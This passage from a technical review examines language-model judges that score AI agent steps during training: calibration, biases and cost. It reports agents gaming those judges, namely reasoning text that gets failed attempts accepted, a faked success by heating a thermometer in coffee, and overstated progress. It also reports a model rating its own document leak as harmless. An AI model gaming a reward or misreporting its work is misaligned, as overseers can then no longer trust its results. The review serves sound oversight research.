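An offset cancels only if it is the same for every step in the comparison. Liu and colleagues' groups mixed early and late steps, so a judge that overestimated value more as an attempt went on would give late steps extra credit. Calculating progress by subtracting each value score from the next has the same weakness. If the overestimate grows by 0.02 per step, a step that achieves nothing, such as looking around a second time, appears to make 0.02 of progress.

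The scale of the judge's approval scores matters most when the developer adds them to an immediate reward. Suppose action A earns 0.10 immediately and has a future value of 0.50, while action B earns nothing immediately and has a future value of 0.70. B is better, with a total of 0.70 against 0.60 for A. If the judge ranks the future values correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.08, scoring A 0.56 and B 0.64, the agent learns to choose A, because A's total is now 0.66 and B's is 0.64. Adding 0.2 to both scores would not change the agent's choice, but the agent will choose wrongly whenever the gap between the scores is smaller than 0.10.

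Exaggerated gaps between predicted values cause the opposite mistake, as the log-odds did in the earlier shortcut example. If neither action earns an immediate reward, as in most steps of the household tasks, ranking the two actions correctly is enough. A later section covers a test of calibrated approval in a gridworld.

Calibration also matters when a developer uses a score to decide how much effort to spend. Park and colleagues calculate how many attempts are needed for at least one to succeed with probability C:

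n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

If a judge estimates an attempt's probability of success, p, at 0.9, two attempts appear to be enough for a 99% chance of at least one success (C = 0.99). If p is really 0.3, two attempts give only a 51% chance, and 13 are needed. Tests on mathematics problems showed this kind of overestimation. With the judge's original scores, Llama-3.1-8B made about one attempt per problem and solved 46.7%. With recalibrated scores, it made 23 on average and solved 62.2%, close to the 64.4% it reached with 64 attempts at every problem.

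### Forecasts of an agent's success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) come close to testing whether models can predict the value of agent actions in advance in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave 100 difficult software tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. It could read the code but not run it. The table shows the average estimates in percent.

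| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attempt | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| After 50% | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| After 75% | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the attempt | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

All but one of these averages are too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed attempts were 0.7 or more, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

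The estimates fell during the attempts, but by about as much for successes as for failures. Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 between the first and second checkpoints, while its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its estimates moved closer to the success rate but did not better predict which attempts would succeed. The AUROC figures are imprecise with 100 tasks (the 95% interval for GPT's final estimates ran from 0.46 to 0.70), but the gap between 73% and 35% is far too large to be due to chance.

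Agents also overestimate their chances of success when they judge their own work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than at the first step, and reasoning models had no advantage.

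It is unclear why Claude's confidence rose here and fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The models and tasks differed, and it may matter whether an agent assesses its own work or reads a record of another agent's. A developer can't assume that a judge's offset stays constant during an attempt.

*ResearchGym* (2026) gives an example of such optimism in a long task. An agent trying to improve a machine-learning method wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

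### Process reward models

Fine-tuned judges can be overconfident too. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores steps in mathematical solutions. They had several language models complete partial solutions many times and compared the judge's scores with the share of completions that reached the right answer. The table gives the ECE before and after they fine-tuned the judge for calibration. MATH500 resembles the calibration data, while AIME consists of harder competition problems.

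| Model solving the problems | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error. One reason is that the judge's input doesn't identify the model that will finish the solution, so a partial solution gets the same score whether that model is weak or strong. The judge is also trained on whether steps are correct, and a weak model can take a correct step and still fail.

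The drop in ECE to 0.004 is weak evidence that the judge improved. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a judge that gave every problem a score near 0 would have about the same ECE. Park and colleagues warn that a judge can get a low ECE by predicting the same value every time.

### Calibration on a new agent

A developer can also train a predictor directly on how past attempts ended. *EarlyEval* (2026) does this to avoid the cost of running agents to the end of benchmark tasks. It cuts past attempts into partial trajectories, labels each with the attempt's final outcome, and trains one predictor for success and another for failure.

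*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested predictors of this type on agents absent from their training data. The predictors used decision trees instead of a language model, and the data came from ten coding agents. Calibration held up well on average. After a correction for differences in success rates, confidence exceeded the observed frequency by 0.017 for success predictions and 0.042 for failure predictions.

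Two large errors persisted in every check. The success predictor was overconfident by 0.138 for GPT-5 mini, and the failure predictor by 0.111 for Claude Opus 4.6. Cao couldn't establish the same pattern on a second benchmark, where the success predictor never reached the confidence needed for a decision about GPT-5 mini. Still, good average calibration across agents is weak evidence of good calibration for the particular agent being trained.

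### Distance from the end of the task

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) measured how discrimination changes during an attempt. Agents built on five open models searched the web for answers to difficult questions and reported their confidence at every step. Halfway through, no confidence measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Once the agent had finished, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.85.

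The researchers attribute this mainly to agents changing direction. In one attempt, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it combined the clues and found the right person. The low early scores were for searches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction. Before the last change, confidence was almost uncorrelated with success (below 0.15), but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 over the next five steps.

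A low AUROC early in an attempt can reflect real uncertainty about the outcome rather than the judge's error. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success at the start, a perfect judge gives 0.5 to all of them, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. Near the end, when little can still change, the same judge's Brier score approaches 0. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) shows for robots that the forecast that minimizes the squared error is the expected success given the trajectory so far, however uncertain the outcome is. Separating the judge's error from real uncertainty requires repeated continuations from the same point.

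Calibration can improve during an attempt and then worsen. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error was 0.35 before the attempt, 0.32 at the halfway point, 0.19 after 75% of the steps and 0.42 at the end. Developers therefore need to check early and late steps separately.

Pooling steps from attempts of different lengths can also distort the measurement. In Hathidara's tests on ALFWorld, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of attempts, but only 6% of the steps came from successful attempts because failures were about four times as long. A judge could therefore get a good AUROC over all steps by simply lowering its score as the step count rises. Scoring this way did better than the agent's stated confidence over whole attempts but was no better than chance on the first three steps.

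### Recalibration after the fact

The cheapest remedy that uses outcomes leaves the judge alone and converts its scores. Sigmoid recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, replaces a score s with

1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The developer chooses a and b to fit a sample of scores with known outcomes. For the ten invented predictions, a = 4.48 and b = −3.18 turn 0.8 into 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.2. On those ten, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.20. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the predictions hasn't changed.

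A small sample can be enough to fit only two numbers. *LProp* (2026), which predicts failures of question-answering agents, used between 103 and 123 examples. For step scores, the examples should come from many different attempts. The steps of one attempt share an outcome, so a hundred steps from five attempts provide only five independent results.

Isotonic recalibration can use any curve that never falls as the score rises. It can correct a judge that is accurate at low scores and too optimistic at high ones, but it needs more data and can create ties. If steps scored 0.5 succeed 40% of the time in the sample and equally many steps scored 0.6 succeed 30%, the method gives both groups 0.35.

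Sigmoid recalibration reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the AUROC was only 0.58, so the new estimates were probably close to 35% for almost every task. They would give a good idea of how often the agent succeeds but would be of very little help in deciding which attempts to trust.

Using one curve for all tasks also fails when the judge's error depends on the task. Park and colleagues found that simple conversions often helped with weak models, whose chances the judge overestimated fairly consistently, but generally failed on AIME. Their fine-tuned judge could account for the question type and the step's position. Training it required 500 questions and many continuations from every partial solution.

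### Averages and skeptical prompts

Some ways of reducing calibration error don't require outcome data. One is to average a model's estimates, though this doesn't remove optimism that the estimates share. When Kaddour and colleagues averaged GPT's estimates from before and after the attempt, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, compared with 0.35 and 0.42 for the separate estimates. Taking the lower of the two estimates instead reduced the ECE to 0.32.

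Asking the judge to look for bugs before estimating worked better. It lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so the prompt only made them lower overall, and recalibration is a better way to do that. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 for bad solutions and 0.08 for good ones, which suggests that it was finding real problems, although the difference could be due to chance.

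Another way to try to improve calibration is to show a model its own record. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row, chosen so that each model could do about half of them, and let the models see their earlier results. Some models became less overconfident, but all of them still overestimated their chances by the ninth job.

### Training on a proper scoring rule

A developer can also reward a model for accurate forecasts, but some scoring rules favor exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.7 and the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for forecasting 0.7, but only 0.3 for forecasting 1. If the penalty is the squared difference instead, the averages are 0.21 and 0.3, so the model does best by forecasting the true chance.

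Hathidara trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent that stated its chance of success with every action, using the squared difference between that chance and the outcome. The agent made six attempts at each task, and each attempt's outcome was the label for all its steps. This method requires many attempts with known outcomes and access to the model's weights. Four versions of the reward, each with an extra term to keep the forecasts from collapsing, lowered the ECE on ALFWorld from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing the success rate.

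Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The average forecast fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Discrimination also improved. The AUROC on the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, but mainly because the agent got better at recognizing difficult tasks, which is of little use for comparing actions in the same situation. The agent didn't become measurably better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, though a version trained on TextWorld did in its first few steps.

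### Outcomes that enter through recalibration

Recalibration makes approval depend slightly on outcomes, which MONA is meant to prevent. Suppose some of the successes in the sample came from dipping the thermometer in coffee. A sigmoid fitted to the sample will raise scores generally, but with only two parameters it can't single out the coffee step. If the judge rated the coffee step below the microwave step, the recalibrated scores will keep that order, but the weight of approval relative to an immediate reward will change.

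Fine-tuning on the same outcomes is much riskier because it can train the judge to rate the coffee step highly. Isotonic recalibration lies between the two because it uses more information about the outcomes but never reverses the order of two scores. Fitting a separate curve for each type of task uses still more of that information.

The amount also grows with every refit, and the curve has to be refit as the agent changes. If the agent has started to cheat since the last fit, the new sample will overstate how often it really succeeds. A developer can reduce this error by fitting the curve only to attempts whose success someone has checked independently of the reward.

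## Systematic biases in rating agent actions

A judge is biased when its score changes with something that doesn't change the action's value. For example, it might score the same action 0.5 or 0.8 depending on how the agent describes it. Recalibration can correct a judge that is too optimistic about everything, but it can't do much about this bias because it works from the score alone and gives every 0.8 the same correction.

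### How to test for a bias

The standard test is to hold the action fixed, change one feature of what the judge reads, and measure how far the score moves. Some of the movement may be noise, since a judge can also change its answer when it reads the same prompt twice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* corrects for this. It compares eight decision models with seven general language models as judges of pairs of chat answers, and measures

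excess = share of verdicts that change with the feature − share that change on a plain repeat

If an invented citation changes 12 of 100 verdicts and repeating the query unchanged changes 9, the excess is 3 in 100. The median decision model looks more robust than the median language model of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when measured by raw changes, but in only three when measured by the excess, because decision models rarely change a verdict by chance.

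A bias's effect on accuracy also depends on which answer has the feature that triggers it. The decision models were less likely to choose answers with invented citations. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was in the better one. A test that put citations only in worse answers would have recorded this bias as an improvement in accuracy.

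Counting only changed verdicts misses smaller shifts in probability. When the researchers varied citations, order, claimed majorities or emotional tone, the median decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. Repeating a prompt unchanged moved the probability by 0.003. These smaller shifts also matter when a developer uses the probability as a reward.

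A test that changes one feature of an agent's step to check for bias must leave the step's value unchanged. A step's value depends on what the agent does next, and a statement such as "I will heat the mug next" is evidence about that. A judge that raises its score for an honest plan is therefore reasoning correctly. A fair test uses recorded attempts, in which the later actions are already fixed, and changes only the words.

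### Order, length and tone

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in language models that judged chat assistants. The models favored answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves.

The order of the answers now has little effect on general models' verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapping the two answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 more for the five from 2026. Decision models are still affected, with an excess of 8 for JEV and 24 for the small model Tev1, although every prompt told the judge to ignore the order. The cause could be their fine-tuning, the typed request, the missing explanation or the readout, but the experiment couldn't separate these. Developers can remove the effect by running the judge on both orders and averaging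 the two probabilities, since each answer then appears once in each position. This doubles the cost, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Longer answers no longer have a general advantage. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five models from 2026 penalized the better answer when it was padded, as did three of the eight decision models.

Tone had the largest effect on decision models. When the better answer sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the general models of 2026 were about as sensitive. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the answers and may have made them less clear. For most features, a judge's uncertainty helps identify the verdicts most likely to be affected. The features changed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9,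 so passing close calls to a second judge would catch many of the errors. This doesn't work for tone or for citations on the better answer, because both also overturned confident verdicts.

All these figures are for chat answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists order and length among the biases that also affect judges comparing agent trajectories, and adds a preference for trajectories with more steps, even when the extra steps achieve nothing. There seem to be no published effect sizes for single agent steps. Order can't matter when the judge scores one action at a time. A command like "go to microwave" leaves little room for padding or tone, which would mostly appear in the text the agent writes around the command.

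### A judge rating its own work

In the MONA experiments with language models, the judge was a frozen copy of the agent, so any preference for its own work would affect every step it scored.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) separates two effects. One is a model's preference for its own outputs over other candidates. Earlier studies of text found this preference and showed that it extends to the outputs of related models. One proposed mechanism is familiarity, since models score predictable text higher, and their own text is predictable to them. Some of the preference may be deserved, because a strong model's answers may be better.

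Models can also rate the same action higher when it is presented as their own, a difference that the action's quality can't explain. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for software issues and rate whether the patches were correct, using the software's tests as the reference. When the patch was presented in a new conversation as material from the user, the ratings separated correct from incorrect patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch as a follow-up to its own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones.

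In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that contained a security hole.

Telling the judge who wrote the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point on a 10-point scale. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, and it was much weaker when a different model had written the patch. A larger reasoning budget didn't reliably reduce it. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's commitment to their past choices, but they leave the mechanism to later work.

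To remedy this, developers can put the action into a new conversation before asking for a score. Asking in a follow-up question can reuse computation from the agent's own conversation, but it makes the score less accurate. Developers can easily miss this loss if they test the judge on patches from other models, where the AUROC is 0.99 in every format. The experiments mostly covered single actions, so the size of the effect in a long task is unknown. A new conversation also doesn't reduce the judge's preference for familiar text. Using a judge from another model family is the obvious way to address that preference, though Khullar and colleagues didn't measure how much it helps.

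### The agent's own account

With most actions, an agent also writes why it is taking the action, what it expects, or whether it has succeeded. The agent's actions and observations may contradict this text. Studies of chat judges don't cover this situation, because in a chat the judge rates the text itself.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides the most direct measurement. Across 800 attempts at web tasks, changing only the agent's stated reasoning raised the rate at which judges accepted failed attempts by up to 90%. The judges rated whole attempts, not single steps. Giving them better instructions and more computation reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

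A likely reason is that the agent's text states in one sentence what the judge would otherwise have to work out from a series of screens. If so, letting the judge inspect the environment itself might help, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example where this wasn't enough. An agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database, and the judge confirmed that all of them had arrived. But the judge had also read a false verdict from a supposed expert, and it deferred to that verdict, failing the run with a score of 0.70. Without the verdict, the same judge gave 0.99. This is a single example, and the false claim came from a third party and lowered the score.

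Fine-tuning may make judges defer more to claimed majority opinion. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, telling Qwen3.8-27B that most people preferred the worse chat answer changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance. The same claim changed 26 and 27 of 100 for two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B.

### Whether to show the judge the explanation

Farquhar and colleagues would let an agent explain its action before the overseer approves it, although this increases the risk of single-step reward hacking. Under their method, MONA, an agent gains nothing by writing text that will raise the approval of its later steps, because training gives the present step no credit for them. It can still gain by making the present step sound good, and words are the easiest way to do this because they don't have to change anything in the environment.

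The main argument for showing the judge the agent's explanation is that some useful steps look pointless without it. Suppose an agent that is archiving photos opens the trash folder. It may be looking for a missing photo, or it may have lost track of the task. A judge that can't tell which will probably give the step a middling score, so training won't teach the agent to look there. MONA restricts an agent to plans that its overseer can see the point of, and explanations let the overseer see the point of more plans. Explanations also help the judge predict what this agent will do next, which affects the step's value and may not be clear from the history. Finally, an agent may openly state a plan that the judge ought to reject, such as warming the thermometer, and the judge can't object to that plan without reading it.

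However, an agent's explanation can be false, and the judges above were poor at discounting false ones. Judges can also do well without explanations. JEV did not receive the agents' reasoning in Liu and colleagues' training runs, and the AgentRM judge still helped when Xia and colleagues removed the reasoning and all observations.

That evidence is weaker for approval than it looks, because the AgentRM judge chose among finished attempts and JEV's most useful scores came from hindsight. A judge that sees the later steps can tell what an earlier action was for, so an explanation is mostly redundant. A foresight judge may have no other way to find out, so explanations are most useful when the judge has the least evidence to check them against.

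A developer could remove an agent's claims about the present from the judge's input but treat its plans differently. An observation can settle a claim such as "The mug is hot", so the judge gains little from the agent's word. The judge can't yet check a plan such as "I will heat the mug next", but the developer can later compare it with what the agent did.

Another option is to score every step twice, with and without the explanation, and use the lower score. An explanation could then lower the reward, for example by admitting to a bad plan, but never raise it. The disadvantages are that explaining a good but unusual plan wouldn't improve its score, and that the agent would have a reason not to mention bad plans.

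No published experiment seems to have compared training with and without the agent's explanations in what the judge sees. It would be easy to score recorded steps of known value both ways. If explanations raise the scores of bad steps as much as those of good ones, they don't help the judge tell the two apart. Until someone shows that they do help a particular judge, it seems safer to leave them out of the reward, because training will push the agent toward whatever wording scores best. People or a separate model can still read the explanations for signs of trouble.

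### Leniency

Judges remain lenient when the agent's text is hidden. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave judges only the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks, and the judges still approved many failures. Leniency is a general tendency to approve rather than a reaction to one feature, so measuring it requires attempts with known results. The table shows the percentage of successes and failures that five judges recognized, first with ordinary prompting and then with a two-step method that the researchers propose.

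| Judge | Successes, ordinary | Failures, ordinary | Successes, two-step | Failures, two-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96 | 34 | 90 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 | 40 | 92 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 88 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 92 | 53 | 91 | 71 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 86 | 78 | 85 | 87 |

Stronger judges were less lenient, and stronger agents were harder to judge. Using a judge from a different model family than the agent didn't help much.

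Several standard remedies also did little. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, a judge that reasoned briefly before answering recognized 47% of failures. The rate rose to 48% with a majority vote over several answers, 53% with criteria written for the benchmark, and 55% with extended reasoning. Removing the "partial success" option, so that the judge could answer only "success" or "failure", lowered the rate to 36%. Voting can't help much because, on failed attempts, a single sampled verdict was right only about half the time.

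Andrade and colleagues suspect that the judges have the knowledge to recognize good behavior but don't use it when rating an attempt. The judges often wrote reasoning that justified the flawed attempt. In the two-step method, the judge therefore describes what a good attempt would involve, based on the task and the opening screen, before it reads the actual attempt and compares the two.

This increased the share of failures that judges recognized by up to 25 points and their accuracy by up to 14 points, but they also rejected more successes. Some of these rejections were defensible. For example, when the task was to buy the cheapest product of some kind, the benchmark accepted an agent that bought the first search result if it happened to be the cheapest, but the two-step judge objected that the agent had never compared prices.

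The method also helped when the judge supervised an agent during the task and could see only the attempt so far. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with the ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. On a two-part robot task, the ordinary judge made complete failures less common but lowered the share of fully completed attempts from 24% to 16%. The two-step judge raised that share to 32%. The first step needs only the goal and the starting situation, so a foresight judge could use it without learning anything about the outcome.

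Judges are also lenient when rating single agent steps. Fan and colleagues found that when the two judges they examined misjudged a neutral step, they usually rated it as useful, which narrows the gap in ratings between good steps and neutral ones. No comparable measurement seems to exist for foresight.

### Visible progress and known endings

A foresight judge can also overrate steps that visibly complete part of the goal, as JEV did with the cold mug. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this bias properly when they removed the easier subgoal of placing the mug, since going to the microwave is the right step with or without it. JEV then switched to preferring the microwave, but it was choosing actions in that test, not scoring them. The evidence that the bias affects scoring comes mostly from the one mug episode.

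The remedies have mixed results. The worked example about a mug did little for JEV and made Decider worse, but it raised GPT Decisions' success rate from 20.8% to 32.1%. It also raised Qwen's from 41.7% to 58.3% when Qwen's answer was restricted to the listed options. These figures are again for models choosing actions, and nobody seems to have tried the example on a model judging them.

A short delay before scoring helped in the mug episode, but unevenly. When JEV was given the first quarter of the rest of the attempt, its score for putting the cold mug away fell from 0.90 to 0.52. Its score for going to the microwave was still only 0.19, and rose to 0.40 when JEV was given half of the rest. A brief look ahead may therefore be enough to expose a false success but not to credit a preparatory step. Liu and colleagues suggest revising scores as later steps arrive, which would give up some of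 the protection that comes from scoring an action before seeing what follows.

Seeing how the attempt ends creates the opposite problem, because people judge decisions by their results even when the person deciding couldn't have known them. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated a 1988 experiment in which a doctor decides to perform a risky heart operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.66 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died. In a later round, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

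Language-model judges of agent steps probably do something similar, as JEV's nearly uniform hindsight scores on the value question suggest. But nobody seems to have tested this directly by continuing an attempt from the same step, once to a success and once to a failure, and comparing the judge's scores for that step.

Not all of the difference would be bias. Suppose a judge thinks a step is equally likely to have a value of 0.8 or 0.4. A success makes 0.8 more likely, and the judge's best estimate rises from 0.6 to

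(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

After a failure, the same reasoning gives 0.50. A perfect reasoner would therefore show a gap of 0.17, and only a larger gap would be evidence of bias in the judge.

Asking the progress question is the remedy with the best evidence, although Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the ending still shifts the scores. Fan and colleagues also didn't measure whether their instruction to ignore hindsight worked. Hiding the ending is the only remedy certain to work, but the judge then faces the problems of forecasting the outcome.

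## What judging costs, by model and by person

Averaging several judgments, adding a second judge or giving a judge more time to reason can reduce errors, but each makes scores more expensive. Without these additions, a score costs very little, as one complete training run shows.

Liu and colleagues updated each agent 150 times. Before each update, the agent made 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks, and an attempt in ALFWorld could last up to 30 actions. The judge therefore had to score at most

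150 × 16 × 8 × 30 = 576,000 actions

In WebShop, attempts stopped at 15 actions, so a run had at most 288,000 actions. JEV cost $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. With the 1.5-billion-parameter agent, judging cost $30.07 for ALFWorld and $22.21 for WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter agent, it cost $24.50 for ALFWorld and $26.83 for WebShop. The $30.07 ALFWorld run used about 716 million input tokens for 19,200 attempts, so judging a whole attempt cost about 0.16 cents.

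These bills cover hindsight progress scores, for which JEV reread the whole trajectory for each action. Foresight scores should cost roughly half as much, because a judge that stops at the current action reads only half the trajectory on average.

A person doing the same work at 30 seconds per action would need 4,800 hours to score 576,000 actions. That is more than two years of full-time work and would cost $72,000 at $15 an hour. The assumed speed appears optimistic compared with published speeds. In *ARM* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, people who only had to choose between +1, 0 and −1 labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, or just under two minutes per sample.

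Labelling was much slower in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). People spent over 5,000 person-hours labelling every step of 305 long computer tasks averaging 55.1 steps each, or about 18 minutes per step. They worked from screenshots, and each step needed four labels and an independent check by a second person. A one-line ALFWorld command is much quicker to read, so 30 seconds may be close for the household tasks.

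### Prices since 2023

In early comparisons, models cost less than people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference between two summaries cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4. Those estimates left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people spent a total of 86.5 hours evaluating agents on a set of AI development tasks, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour. A model prompted to act as the judge did the evaluation in 11 minutes for $29.63, and a model judge that could look things up itself took two hours and cost $30.58.

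Token prices have fallen a lot since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens. By November, GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, cost $0.10, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on his blog. The table applies his prices to the ALFWorld run. It assumes 716 million input tokens for every judge and, in the last column, 500 reasoning tokens for each of 576,000 actions. All amounts are in US dollars, and every run cost except JEV's is an estimate.

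| Judge | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Run without reasoning | Run with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEV | 0.042 | 0 | 30 | not available |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 72 | 216 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1 | 5 | 716 | 2,156 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | 1,432 | 4,312 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 5,728 | 17,248 |

Even Astra with reasoning would cost less than a quarter of the $72,000 for a person, so a developer could pay for a much stronger model than the cheapest judge and still save most of that money.

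Such figures go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% at the end of July 2026. Input to GPT-6 Luna costs half the reduced price. Google, by contrast, scheduled the price of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1.

Token prices alone also don't determine which judge is cheaper, because models use different numbers of tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same basic prices as GPT-6 Luna, but in benchmark figures that Willison reproduces, Haiku cost $0.25 per task at a very high reasoning setting and Luna cost $0.10. Decision models can save money because they write nothing. In Liu and colleagues' hindsight tests, Decider cost about 43% less per score than its base model, Qwen, when Qwen wrote its scores as text, and GPT Decisions cost about 28% less than GPT-6 Luna. Reading Qwen's yes-or-no probabilities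 cost about 1.5 times as much as using Decider.

### Longer tasks

A run of 30-action attempts is cheap partly because the attempts are short. Suppose an attempt has T steps of s tokens each, and a foresight judge scores every step separately with its full history. It reads the first step T times, the second T − 1 times, and so on. If the instructions take p tokens, the total is

pT + sT(T + 1)/2

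The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table shows that term for steps of 100 tokens, along with three other ways of scoring. The stored-history column converts discounted tokens into their full-price equivalent.

| Steps in the attempt | Foresight, one request per step | Foresight with stored history | Hindsight, one request per step | All steps in one request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
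| 10 | 5,500 | 1,700 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 46,500 | 8,100 | 90,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 505,000 | 62,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 4,515,000 | 486,000 | 9,000,000 | 30,000 |

Lengthening attempts from 30 steps to 300 makes foresight judging 97 times as expensive. At GPT-6 Luna's input price, the cost of judging 19,200 attempts would rise from about $90 to $8,700.

With prompt caching, the provider stores its computation for text the model has already read and charges less when the next request begins with the same text, so the prompt must put the history first and the question last. On its current models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Caching saves almost 90% on long attempts, but the cost still grows with the square of the attempt's length. The stored text should come from the judge's own requests, because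 judging inside the agent's conversation would bias the scores.

OpenAI also offers batch processing at half price. This suits labeling a dataset better than training an agent, because training needs the scores before every update.

Scoring all steps in one request lets the judge read the trajectory only once. Wang and colleagues first asked a separate question for every combination of step and subgoal, which could mean thousands of requests per task. They then tried one request per step, telling the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. Finally, they sent the whole trajectory and asked for all the labels at once. This took about 145,000 input tokens per task on average, or 2,600 per step. Rereading the full history at every step would have taken about 28 times as many for a task of average length.

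Only GPT-5.6 models accepted requests with hundreds of screenshots, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors. A bigger drawback for approval is that a judge that reads the whole trajectory before answering is judging in hindsight, so a prompted foresight judge can't use the cheapest arrangement. A fine-tuned judge with a numerical output can avoid this problem, because a standard language model's computation at each position uses only the text before it. A single pass over the trajectory can therefore produce a foresight score after every step.

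Long prompts can also cost more per token. According to Willison, Haiku's input price rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens. At 2,600 tokens per step, a computer-using agent would reach that threshold after about 38 steps. A developer could show the judge only the last few steps, so that the total cost grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the judge might then miss that the agent skipped an earlier step, such as heating a mug.

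The remaining way to save is to judge fewer steps. The PROVER method, in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a judge only to pick out a segment of the attempt that may have been decisive. The agent then continues from there several times, and the outcomes determine the credit. This replaces most of the judging with extra work for the agent. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) instead saves on training labels by labeling only the mathematical solutions that the current judge is most uncertain about, and it reports an annotation cost of 6% of the usual amount.

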